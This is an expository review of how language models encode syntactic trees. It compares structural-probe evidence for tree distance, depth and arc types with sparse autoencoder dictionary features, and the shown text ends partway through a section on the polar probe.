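# Syntactic trees in language models: geometry of a subspace or sparse dictionary features

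## Parse trees, activation vectors and sparse dictionaries

Syntax is the way words combine into sentences, and linguists usually describe it with a tree. Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, normally without any trees in the training data. Even so, researchers can recover a good part of a sentence's tree from the numbers a model computes while processing the sentence. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on transformers, the dominant type of language model, and concludes that these models encode a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge.

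How language models encode syntax is less settled. Some researchers train a probe on parsed sentences and find a small subspace of the model's activations in which the arrangement of the words resembles the parse tree. Others train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without parses. The SAE breaks each activation vector into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction has one meaning. It isn't obvious that the two descriptions are compatible, since a tree is made of relations among words and a dictionary is a list of separate directions. The open question is whether a direction in the dictionary can represent a property such as "three levels down in the tree" or "object of the verb".

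### Two trees for one sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, analyse the sentence *I prefer the morning flight through Denver* in two ways. In a dependency tree every word except one hangs from another word, its head. The link between them is an arc, and it carries a label for the grammatical relation. The word without a head is the root, here *prefer*:

```
prefer
├── I                (nsubj: subject)
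└── flight           (obj: object)
    ├── the          (det: determiner)
    ├── morning      (compound)
    └── Denver       (nmod: noun modifier)
        └── through  (case: preposition)
```

The labels come from Universal Dependencies, an annotation project with 37 relations for use across more than 100 languages. Jurafsky and Martin require a dependency tree to have one root with no incoming arc, exactly one incoming arc for every other word, and a unique path from the root to each word. A sentence of *n* words therefore has *n* − 1 arcs between words, and exactly one path joins any two words if we ignore the arcs' direction.

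Tree distance is the number of arcs on that path. *The* and *flight* are at distance 1 although *morning* stands between them, while the neighbours *flight* and *through* are at distance 2. Tree depth is the distance to the root. The two quantities are linked. If *m* is the lowest word that sits above both *i* and *j* (or is one of them), then

$$\text{distance}(i,j) = \text{depth}(i) + \text{depth}(j) - 2\,\text{depth}(m).$$

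For *morning* and *through*, the meeting point is *flight*, so their distance is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. Distances alone do not determine the root. The chain *I* – *prefer* – *flight* would have the same distances if *I* were the root, so a method that recovers every distance correctly still does not identify the head or the relation labels.

Words in embedded clauses sit deeper in the parse tree. *Counting trees* (Dobrovoljc, 2026) explains the annotation scheme with the sentence *She stayed while I lit the fire*. There, *lit* depends on *stayed*, *fire* on *lit* and *the* on *fire*, so the article is at depth 3.

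A constituency tree groups words into phrases nested inside larger phrases. The evidence for such groups is that they behave as units: Jurafsky and Martin, in *Constituency Grammars* (2026), point out that *three parties from Brooklyn* can stand before a verb and that *from* alone cannot. With one pair of brackets for each phrase, the flight sentence becomes:

```
(S (NP I) (VP prefer (NP the (Nom (Nom (Nom morning) flight) (PP through (NP Denver))))))
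```

S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase, PP a prepositional phrase, and Nom a noun with its modifiers but without its article. A word's constituency depth is the number of phrases that contain it, which here is the number of brackets open around it.

| Word | Head | Tree depth | Constituency depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | prefer | 1 | 2 |
| prefer | none (root) | 0 | 2 |
| the | flight | 2 | 3 |
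| morning | flight | 2 | 6 |
| flight | prefer | 1 | 5 |
| through | Denver | 3 | 5 |
| Denver | flight | 2 | 6 |

The two measures can order words differently. *The* is deeper than *flight* in the dependency tree but shallower in the constituency tree. Both measures also depend on conventions. A scheme that made prepositions the heads of their nouns would swap the depths of *through* and *Denver*, and a grammar without the Nom layers would give smaller constituency depths. Anyone claiming that a model "represents depth" therefore needs to specify the type of tree and the annotation scheme.

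### Activations, subspaces and linear maps

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of *d* numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use widely, *d* is 768. Layers mix information between tokens, so the activation for *flight* can contain information about *prefer*. In a left-to-right model, a token's activation can only draw on that token and earlier ones. The activation for *the* can therefore hold at most a guess about its arc to *flight*, which appears later.

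A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Its rank is the number of independent directions in it. A linear map from *d* numbers to *k* numbers is a matrix *B* with *k* rows, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the rows are independent, *Bx* depends only on the part of *x* in the rank-*k* subspace the rows span, and the part at right angles to that subspace has no effect. Finding a linear map that reads a property therefore means finding a subspace that holds enough information about it. Rotating the *k* coordinates leaves every distance unchanged, so the subspace has no preferred axes, whereas a dictionary consists of particular directions. This difference causes much of the difficulty in comparing the two accounts.

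For a single number such as tree depth, one row is enough, consisting of a probe vector *p* and a constant *c* such that ⟨*p*, *x*⟩ + *c* comes close to the depth of the word. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) require the average error to stay under a stated tolerance and the claim to name the model, the layer, the property and the distribution of texts. They illustrate why with a study of a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% at predicting whether it held "my stone" or "your stone". Syntactic properties can also be defined in many ways, so a failed probe may mean only that the experimenter picked the wrong version.

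Tree distance is defined for a pair of words, so the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019) applies the same linear map to both words' activations and takes the squared distance between the results. Lee and colleagues note that the restriction to linear maps was meant to keep the probe from learning to parse by itself. A sufficiently flexible probe could work out the tree from the words' identities, and its success would then reveal little about how the model arranges syntactic information.

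### Features as directions, and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form most later work uses. If *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ are the strengths of *m* features in a text and *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ are their directions, the activation is

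$$x = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \dots + f_m a_m.$$

Each strength can be a complicated function of the text, and only the final sum has to be linear. Tree depth could enter this sum as a single feature with strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 along one direction, or as a set of on/off features, one for each depth.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models place on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. The question about syntax is therefore testable only if it is narrowed to one property at one layer of one model.

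A space with *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another. If the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with *d*. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five) it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

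*Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference between features in that pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto either direction gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. Features two steps apart interfere more. Their directions are 144° apart, and the projection falls to about 0.19. The arrangement works only because features seldom occur together.

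Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions are needed to store *m* features when at most *k* are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. If a linear probe has to read every feature, the number grows roughly with *k*² (they prove that *k*² log *m* is enough, and give a nearly matching lower bound). So a feature can be a direction in the activation and still be hard to read linearly because too many other features are present.

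Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model stores it. A probe vector has to be nearly at right angles to the storage directions of the other features, and this can tilt it away from the storage direction of the feature it reads. A poor match between a probe for tree depth and a dictionary direction is therefore weak evidence that the two concern different properties.

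### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the directions and strengths in the sum above from activations alone. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation *x* into a code *z* of *n* numbers, with *n* usually much larger than *d*, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of *x*:

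$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the activation value of one latent, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is that latent's direction. The columns make up the dictionary.

An SAE for the pentagon can have five latents, with the five feature directions as its decoder columns. Each encoder row is the same direction multiplied by 1.45, with a bias of −0.45. When one feature is present at strength 1, its own latent is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours' latents are 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, which rounds to zero, and ReLU removes the interference from the other two by setting their negative values to zero. When two neighbouring features are present together, the correct two latents activate, but both are about 1.45, so the reconstruction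 overshoots.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The squared error favours codes that preserve the activation. It weights all directions equally, so a property that accounts for little of the variation in the activations contributes little to the loss, even if it is linguistically important. The L1 penalty sums the latent values, so it favours codes with few active latents and small values for those that are active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions, and that without a penalty the SAE can reproduce its input without separating the features in it. The penalty also shrinks every active latent towards zero, including those that should be large.

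Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule. Their encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the squared error. Every token gets the same number of active latents, however deeply it is embedded in the sentence. A variant in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number vary from token to token.

Neither objective contains a term for meaning or syntax. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1, which could assign a latent to every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly, but whose code would have no structure worth studying. Whether a dictionary learns latents for syntactic properties depends on whether they help reconstruct the activations with few latents active at a time.

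### Three questions about a dictionary

"Does the SAE represent the tree?" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

To test whether the code as a whole preserves tree information, an experimenter can train a probe on all of *z*, or on the reconstruction, and compare it with a probe on the original activation. Some loss is likely. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Even if the probe recovers the tree, the tree could be spread over thousands of latents, none of which has anything to do with syntax on its own.

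A stricter question is whether a single latent represents a tree property, for instance by being active only on objects of verbs. Gao and colleagues test for such latents on 61 yes/no tasks, fitting a small classifier to each latent separately and keeping the best one for each task. This test can mislead for syntax, because a latent that responds to the word *the* will predict the determiner relation almost perfectly but carries no information about the tree beyond the word itself. A convincing syntactic latent would have to respond to the relation across many words and stay inactive when the same words appear in other roles.

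An intermediate possibility is that a small group of latents represents depth together, as might happen if depth occupies several dimensions. Finding that group is difficult. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes capture, where a compact group of latents covers a structure, from tiling, where no compact group does, either because each latent covers only a small piece (shattering) or because many overlapping latents cover it redundantly (dilution). In both capture and tiling, the SAE doesn't mark which latents belong together, so an experimenter has to work that out from the codes.

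If a single latent carries a property, then so does a group of latents, since one latent counts as a group. If a group carries the property, so does the whole code. But the whole code can carry a property that no smaller group carries, and a group can carry one that no single latent does. The following sections therefore sort their evidence by whether it concerns a single latent, a group or the whole code, because a positive result for the whole code can easily be mistaken for one about a single latent.

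### Kinds of evidence

Supervised probes can show that a model's activations contain tree information that a linear map can recover. Graichen and colleagues coded the outcomes of 147 probing-based studies, and 85% of these recovered syntactic information. However, they warn that journals and conferences favour positive results, and that nearly a third of all the results in their database concern a single model, BERT. Probing activations does not by itself show what a sparse dictionary will contain.

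Mathematical argument can show which sets of directions would reproduce tree distances exactly and which representations a sparsity penalty favours or discourages, but it cannot establish that a trained model resembles the idealised case. Dictionaries trained on artificial grammars come closer to real training, and the correct structure is still known. In a language of nested brackets, for example, the experimenter can compute the depth of every symbol and check each latent against it. However, the models are small and the language has almost no vocabulary. Dictionaries trained on pretrained language models involve real language, but the reference trees come from annotators or parsers, and syntax is hard to separate from word identity, position and meaning.

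All of this evidence concerns what one can read out of a model. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and only an intervention can test use. Researchers can change the activation along a direction, or switch a latent off, and see whether the model's predictions change as the syntactic hypothesis implies. Only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review used interventional methods.

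## Probe evidence for tree distance and depth

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed that a model could store tree distance in the relative positions of its activations. If it does, one linear map should place words that are close in the parse tree close together. They use a structural probe to look for that map.

### How the structural probe works

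The only parameters of the probe are the entries of a matrix *B* with *k* rows and *d* columns. For two words with activations *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ at the same layer, the predicted tree distance is the squared length of the difference after mapping:

$$d_B(i,j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2 = (h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j).$$

If the model splits a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average their activations. Training uses a treebank, a collection of sentences with annotated parse trees. Gradient descent adjusts *B* to minimise

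$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d_T(i,j) - d_B(i,j)^2 \,\right|,$$

where *s* runs over the sentences, |*s*| is the number of words and *d*<sub>*T*</sub> is the tree distance in the annotation. A sentence of *n* words has *n*² pairs, so the division keeps long sentences from dominating. The language model itself stays fixed. For a single sentence one can nearly always find a *B* that works, because a linear map can move twenty vectors in a 768-dimensional space to almost any arrangement. The real test is whether the same *B* also works for sentences outside the training set.

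Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances fit much better than plain distances but did not determine why. Squaring doesn't change the recovered tree, because it keeps the distances in the same order.

To get a tree from the predictions, they compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and skip any pair that would close a loop. Here is an example with invented predictions for the words *prefer the morning flight*:

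| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight – the | 1 | 0.9 | link (correct) |
| the – morning | 2 | 1.0 | link (wrong) |
| flight – morning | 1 | 1.1 | skipped, closes a loop |
| prefer – flight | 1 | 1.2 | link (correct) |
| prefer – morning | 2 | 1.8 | skipped |
| prefer – the | 2 | 2.3 | skipped |

The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true arcs that the spanning tree contains, which here is two out of three. One badly placed pair makes the tree miss an arc, while the error on *prefer – the* does not change the score. UUAS can therefore be high even when some predicted distances are wrong. Hewitt and Manning also report the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances, which compares their rank order over all pairs, including words many arcs apart.

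A depth probe has its own matrix, trained so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector, ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖², approximates the word's depth in the tree. The dependent is the deeper end of an arc, so depths can supply the arc directions that distances leave out. A perfect depth probe would map the root of every sentence to the zero vector, whichever word it was. The squared length is a sum of *k* squares, not a single weighted sum ⟨*p*, *x*⟩ + *c*, so the probe can fit well even if depth is spread over many directions.

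### Scores on ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, an older recurrent language model, and two sizes of BERT, a transformer that reads the whole sentence at once and learns to fill in hidden words. The sentences came from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, with trees in the Stanford Dependencies scheme. They compared the models with four baselines that should contain useful clues but no parse:

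- Linear links every word to the next one and uses no activations.
- ELMo layer 0 gives each word a vector that ignores its context.
- Decay averages the layer-0 vectors of the whole sentence, with a weight that halves for each word of separation.
- Projection passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent layer with random, untrained weights.

| Representation | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
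|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decay | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Projection | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Nearly half of the arcs join neighbouring words, so a probe can score about 50% without any syntactic information. The best baseline reaches 59.8%, about 23 points below BERT-large. The probe recovers little beyond the linear chain of words from the context-free and averaged vectors, so it does not seem able to learn to parse from just any informative vector. Hewitt and Manning looked at the trees from the untrained projection and found mostly simple deviations from that chain.

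Depth scores need to be compared with a baseline, because the untrained projection already reaches a correlation of 0.75, against 0.89 for BERT-large. The difference of 0.14 is the same as for distance. Even a probe on context-free vectors can identify the root in more than half of the sentences, presumably because some words, such as finite verbs, are likely roots and others, such as articles, almost never are.

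Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of rows in *B*. In all three models, UUAS stopped improving at about 64 to 128 rows. ELMo and BERT-large activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the probe needed a sixteenth to an eighth as many. The claim that syntax occupies a low-rank subspace comes from this experiment, but the experiment measured only the arcs recovered by the distance probe. It didn't test how many dimensions are needed for depth, or whether the 64 dimensions also carry information unrelated to syntax.

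### Later models

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained 64-row distance probes on the same treebank for five models and one control. Two of the models are decoders, which read left to right and predict the next word, as current chatbots do.

| Model | Context | Best block | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | whole sentence | 8 of 12 | 81.5 |
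| DeBERTa-v3-base | whole sentence | 9 of 12 | 78.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | whole sentence | 15 of 22 | 76.2 |
| GPT-2 small | left to right | 8 of 12 | 77.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | left to right | 8 of 28 | 78.3 |
| RoBERTa pretrained on shuffled words | whole sentence | 9 of 12 | 9.3 |

These scores come from development data, with one training run per probe, so differences of a point or two are not reliable. Still, the result clearly holds for decoders too. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, does no better than the much smaller BERT-base, so size alone does not seem to make trees easier to recover.

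The control model was pretrained on sentences with their words in random order. Its score of 9.3% shows that the probe and the treebank alone cannot produce good trees. But 9.3% is also far below what Hewitt and Manning got from context-free ELMo vectors. The control therefore shows that word order in pretraining matters, but it is weaker evidence of how much of an ordinary model's score comes from word identity.

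Decoders do this well even though an early word's activation cannot depend on later words. In *I prefer the morning*, the words *the* and *morning* are at distance 1. In *I prefer the morning flight*, they are at distance 2, because both depend on *flight*. A decoder's activations for the first four words are identical in the two sentences, so the probe must predict the same distance in both and cannot fit both perfectly. This error need not lower UUAS, because the activation for *flight* can lie closer to both words than they are to each other, and the spanning tree is then still correct.

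In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and on BERT-large, using about 11,800 web sentences annotated in Universal Dependencies. The probes recovered dependency arcs far more accurately than distances between the raw activations did. But their accuracy fell as the head got deeper in the tree, and for heads at depth 10 they were only about as accurate as the raw activations. Accuracy also falls as words get farther apart in the sentence, and deep arcs can differ in length from shallow ones. To separate the effects of depth and word distance, Diego-Simón and colleagues built sentences such as *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves*, in which every subject is equally far from its verb. Accuracy still fell with depth, with some recovery at the innermost clause. The average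 scores in the tables therefore mostly reflect accuracy on shallow structure.

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) provides a rough positive control for probing newer decoders. It added parse information to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and probed every layer with 3,000 Penn Treebank trees. UUAS rose, mainly in the lower and upper layers, so the probe responds when researchers deliberately strengthen a model's syntax.

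### Evidence for phrases

All of these results concern dependency arcs. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a constituency tree those arcs cover. In the Penn Treebank, 97% of the word groups defined by a dependency tree (a word with everything below it) are also phrases in the constituency tree, but only 54% of the phrases are such groups. A model could therefore lack nearly half of the phrase structure even if all its arcs were readable.

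Arps and colleagues did not look for distances. They gave linear classifiers the joined activations of two neighbouring words and trained them to predict three labels:

- the type of the smallest phrase that contains both words;
- how much deeper or shallower this phrase lies than the one for the previous pair of words;
- the type of any phrase that consists of the first word alone.

Together these labels determine the whole tree. Arps and colleagues scored the trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, reached 82.6%, XLNet 80.5% and BERT 80.4%. BERT with its original word vectors but otherwise random weights reached 51.4%.

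Linear classifiers can recover phrase structure, including relative constituency depth. This result is weaker than the one for arcs, because the classifiers can use a different direction for each label and the activations need not be arranged like the tree. The classifiers also used several layers at once, so the tree need not be present in any single activation.

The same study also tested a simpler task, marking where phrases begin and end. A classifier using 20–30% of a model's neurons (the individual coordinates of its activations) matched the accuracy of one using all of them, and it made little difference which neurons it used. Single neurons are therefore poor candidates for syntactic features, and a dictionary of other directions could in principle provide better ones.

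The evidence on phrases is even thinner for decoders. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) trained GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions whose rules ignore phrase boundaries, then tested whether a probe could identify a phrase's type from the average of the last four layers. Accuracy was expected to be lower on the altered languages. The clearest gap was for a language with partly reversed sentences, in models without position information, and it lasted only for the first 2,000 training steps. The evidence from phrase probing therefore comes mainly from four English models from around 2019, while arc probing covers many languages and decoders of up to 8 billion parameters.

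### A parser with the same matrix

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked why a probe should predict distances at all when researchers already know how to train parsers. They kept the matrix *B* and the distance formula and changed only the training loss. Their parser compares the total length of the annotated tree *T* with that of the shortest spanning tree under the current *B*:

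$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T} d_B(i,j) \;-\; \min_{T'} \sum_{(i,j)\in T'} d_B(i,j).$$

The loss is zero when no other tree is shorter than the annotated one. The comparison between the parser and the structural probe used the last layer of multilingual BERT and Universal Dependencies treebanks in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven languages, including English, where the gap was 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine.

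The structural probe is trained to predict the distance between every two words, however far apart they are in the tree, whereas the parser only has to place linked words near each other and other words far apart. A spanning-tree algorithm then builds the parser's tree. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured distances along the recovered trees, the difference in correlation shrank to an average of 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

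They conclude that UUAS is the better-understood measure and that anyone who prefers another must justify it. Reviewers had already raised a similar objection to Hewitt and Manning, pointing out that one could probe for each word's head directly. Hewitt and Manning answered that they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that all pairs of words are arranged by syntactic distance.

Both positions seem reasonable, because they concern different questions. The parser shows that the structural probe underestimates how much of the tree a linear map can recover. The correlation matters more for whether the activations have the geometry of a tree. UUAS doesn't measure that geometry, since a near/far code could give an excellent UUAS without graded distances.

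### Sentences without sense

A probe might link *chef* to *cooked* because chefs cook, without any information about grammatical structure. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, 2021) replaced words in a dependency treebank with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's *Jabberwocky*. They tested the structural probe and the parser-style probe with the perceptron loss. Accuracy dropped on the invented words, and Diego-Simón and colleagues cite this as evidence that probes may exploit shallow cues.

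The invented words probably never appeared in the language model's training data, so the drop could mean that the probe relied on meaning or that the model could not identify what kind of word each one was. Arps and colleagues therefore replaced a third or two thirds of the words in each sentence with other real words that occur in the same syntactic context, meaning the same part of speech, the same relation to the head and the same relations to any dependents. One resulting sentence begins *Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills*.

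On ordinary sentences, Arps and colleagues' classifier correctly named the smallest phrase containing two words 84.4% of the time for RoBERTa. Accuracy fell to 73.7% when two thirds of the words were replaced in both training and test data, but the lead over the BERT with random weights hardly changed, from 26.5 to 25.2 points. They report a smaller drop than in the Jabberwocky experiment, but concede that some of their altered sentences may be ungrammatical, which would make the remaining drop hard to attribute to meaning. Because they tested a classifier on phrases rather than a distance probe, their results answer the objection to the distance probe only indirectly.

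More direct evidence on distance probes is mixed. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's surprisal (how unexpected it is to the model) had little effect on whether the probe recovered its arc, which suggests that the probe doesn't depend on predictable word combinations. But Vigneaux and colleagues found that relations with more varied heads score lower. Among relations with similar word distances in BERT-base, one extra bit of head diversity (a measure that counts similar words as partly the same) goes with a recovery rate about 8 points lower. The effect has the same sign in all five models, and a fully abstract code for syntax probably wouldn't show it. Most likely, the distances contain real syntactic information whose accuracy depends on the words involved.

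### Non-linear probes

A model could also arrange syntax along a curved surface, which a linear map would distort. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) uses kernels to extend the method to this case. A kernel in effect replaces each activation *h* with a longer vector φ(*h*) of non-linear combinations of its coordinates, and the probe then measures ‖*B*(φ(*h*ᵢ) − φ(*h*ⱼ))‖². This allows curved distance functions without training a deep network.

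Another alternative, the Poincaré probe, maps the vectors into hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. Arps and colleagues report that it reconstructed trees from BERT's middle layers better than the ordinary probe did.

Better scores from these non-linear probes would show that the linear map misses part of the structure or recovers it inefficiently, but they would not refute the linear result. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to parse more accurately than their probe, and they accepted lower scores to make a definite claim about geometry. With a flexible probe, it is also harder to rule out that the probe itself does the parsing. The linear probe is the closer match for the comparison with sparse dictionaries, because an SAE also reconstructs activations by adding up directions.

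### Dependence on the annotation scheme

A probe is trained on trees that follow a particular annotation scheme. In the Stanford scheme that Hewitt and Manning used, a preposition links the two nouns it connects, so in *flight through Denver*, *flight* is at distance 1 from *through* and 2 from *Denver*. Universal Dependencies reverses the two distances. For this reason also, UUAS can't be compared across papers without checking the treebank. Hewitt and Manning regarded distances as fairly robust to such decisions, since a model could encode a different head for a prepositional phrase and still have roughly the same overall arrangement.

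Direct comparison suggests that the scheme still matters. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment comparing Universal Dependencies with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, which makes function words such as prepositions the heads. The structural probe scored higher with Universal Dependencies for both BERT and ELMo in most languages. A scheme can score higher because its trees are easier to predict, for example if they contain more short arcs, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models' representations match Universal Dependencies better. The same source reports that a single linear map recovered tree distances in all the languages tested with multilingual BERT, which is harder to explain by the quirks of one treebank.

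A probe can also reveal structure that is absent from its training trees. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) used English sentences in which a question word has moved from its usual position, as in *What did the chef cook?* They measured the probe distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause. This distance was the same in Universal Dependencies in every condition, but the probe predicted a shorter distance than the baseline when the clause had a finite verb and a longer one when it had an infinitive. The pattern appeared at a majority of layers in all 13 models tested.

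Chen and Chin argue that neither word order nor a general increase in complexity would reverse the sign. They find the pattern consistent with phases, the units in which sentences are built according to Minimalist syntax, a theory in the tradition of Noam Chomsky. This is modest support for the theory, since other accounts might predict the same reversal. But the result undermines the idea that every departure from the annotation is noise. Some of what counts as probe error may be information about the sentence that the annotation scheme leaves out.

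### What a good fit establishes

A good fit shows that some matrix *B*, applied to one layer's activations, gives squared distances that approximately follow the parse tree in new sentences. The baselines make it unlikely that word identity, position or random mixing of context would fit the tree as well. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his account of the work, Hewitt says that a probe tests only a proxy question: whether the model encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a critical review of research on syntax in language models, also distinguishes what the probe learns from what the representations contain, and both from what the model uses in its original task.

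The probe result is some evidence, but not enough to show, that individual dictionary latents represent syntactic trees. The probe measures differences between whole activations after a linear map, and any rotation of the mapped vectors would give the same distances. The result shows that tree structure is linearly readable as a distance, which is equally compatible with a dictionary that has a latent for each depth or relation and one in which no single latent is related to the tree.

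## Probe evidence for the type and direction of arcs

*The cat chases the mouse* and *The mouse chases the cat* differ only in which noun is the subject and which is the object. In both sentences, *cat* and *mouse* are each one arc from *chases* and two arcs from each other, so even a perfect structural probe cannot be used to determine who chases whom. Depth doesn't help, because both nouns are at depth 1.

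The structural probe does not recover the type or direction of an arc because it uses only the length of the difference vector *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ). Swapping the two words reverses this vector but leaves its length unchanged. For two words joined by an arc, training pushes the squared length towards 1 but does not constrain where the vector points. The vector's direction could therefore encode the relation type, and its sign could indicate which word is the head.

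### Clusters in multilingual BERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, studied these directions in a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages. They first checked that structural probes transfer between languages. They tested on each of 11 languages, and a probe trained on the other ten recovered 70.4% of the arcs on average, compared with 76.8% for a probe trained on the language itself.

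"Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT" subtracted the dependent's activation from the head's for each annotated arc and mapped the result into a 32-dimensional probe subspace. It plotted 100,000 of these difference vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. The points formed clusters that largely matched the Universal Dependencies labels, and arcs with the same label in different languages shared a cluster. The probe was trained on trees without labels, so it cannot have memorised the relation types.

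The clusters also depart from the annotation in several ways:

- Adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it form separate clusters, although they have the same label.
- Determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Definite articles at the start of a sentence form a further cluster.
- Oblique modifiers of the verb, such as *in the garden*, generally join the subjects if they come near the start of the sentence and the objects otherwise.
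- Relative pronouns, as in *the man who is hungry*, join subordinating words, as in *I know that she saw me*.

Some of these groups reflect grammatical distinctions that the labels don't mark. Others seem to follow word identity or position. A difference vector contains the dependent's activation, so all arcs to *the* share a component whatever their syntax. Word identity and position probably don't explain all of the grouping, because the clusters were much less coherent when Chi and colleagues randomised the attention layers but kept the trained word vectors and position codes.

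Probes trained on languages that put nearly all adjectives before the noun recovered 84% of French arcs in which the adjective came before the noun and 86% of those in which it came after. The length of the difference vector therefore generalised to an unfamiliar word order, even though its direction separated the two orders.

This evidence is qualitative, since Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters agree with the labels. They acknowledge that t-SNE plots are hard to interpret. They also used the annotation to select the word pairs and to decide which word to subtract from which. The plots suggest that direction distinguishes relations once the arcs are known, but a parser would also have to find the arcs.

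### How the polar probe works

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a probe to use direction as well as length. Like the structural probe, their polar probe consists of one matrix *B*. What they added is an angular loss, which compares arcs two at a time, including arcs from different sentences. If *s* and *s*′ are the difference vectors of two arcs, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

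$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{s,s'} \left(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbf{1}[\text{same relation}]\right)^2.$$

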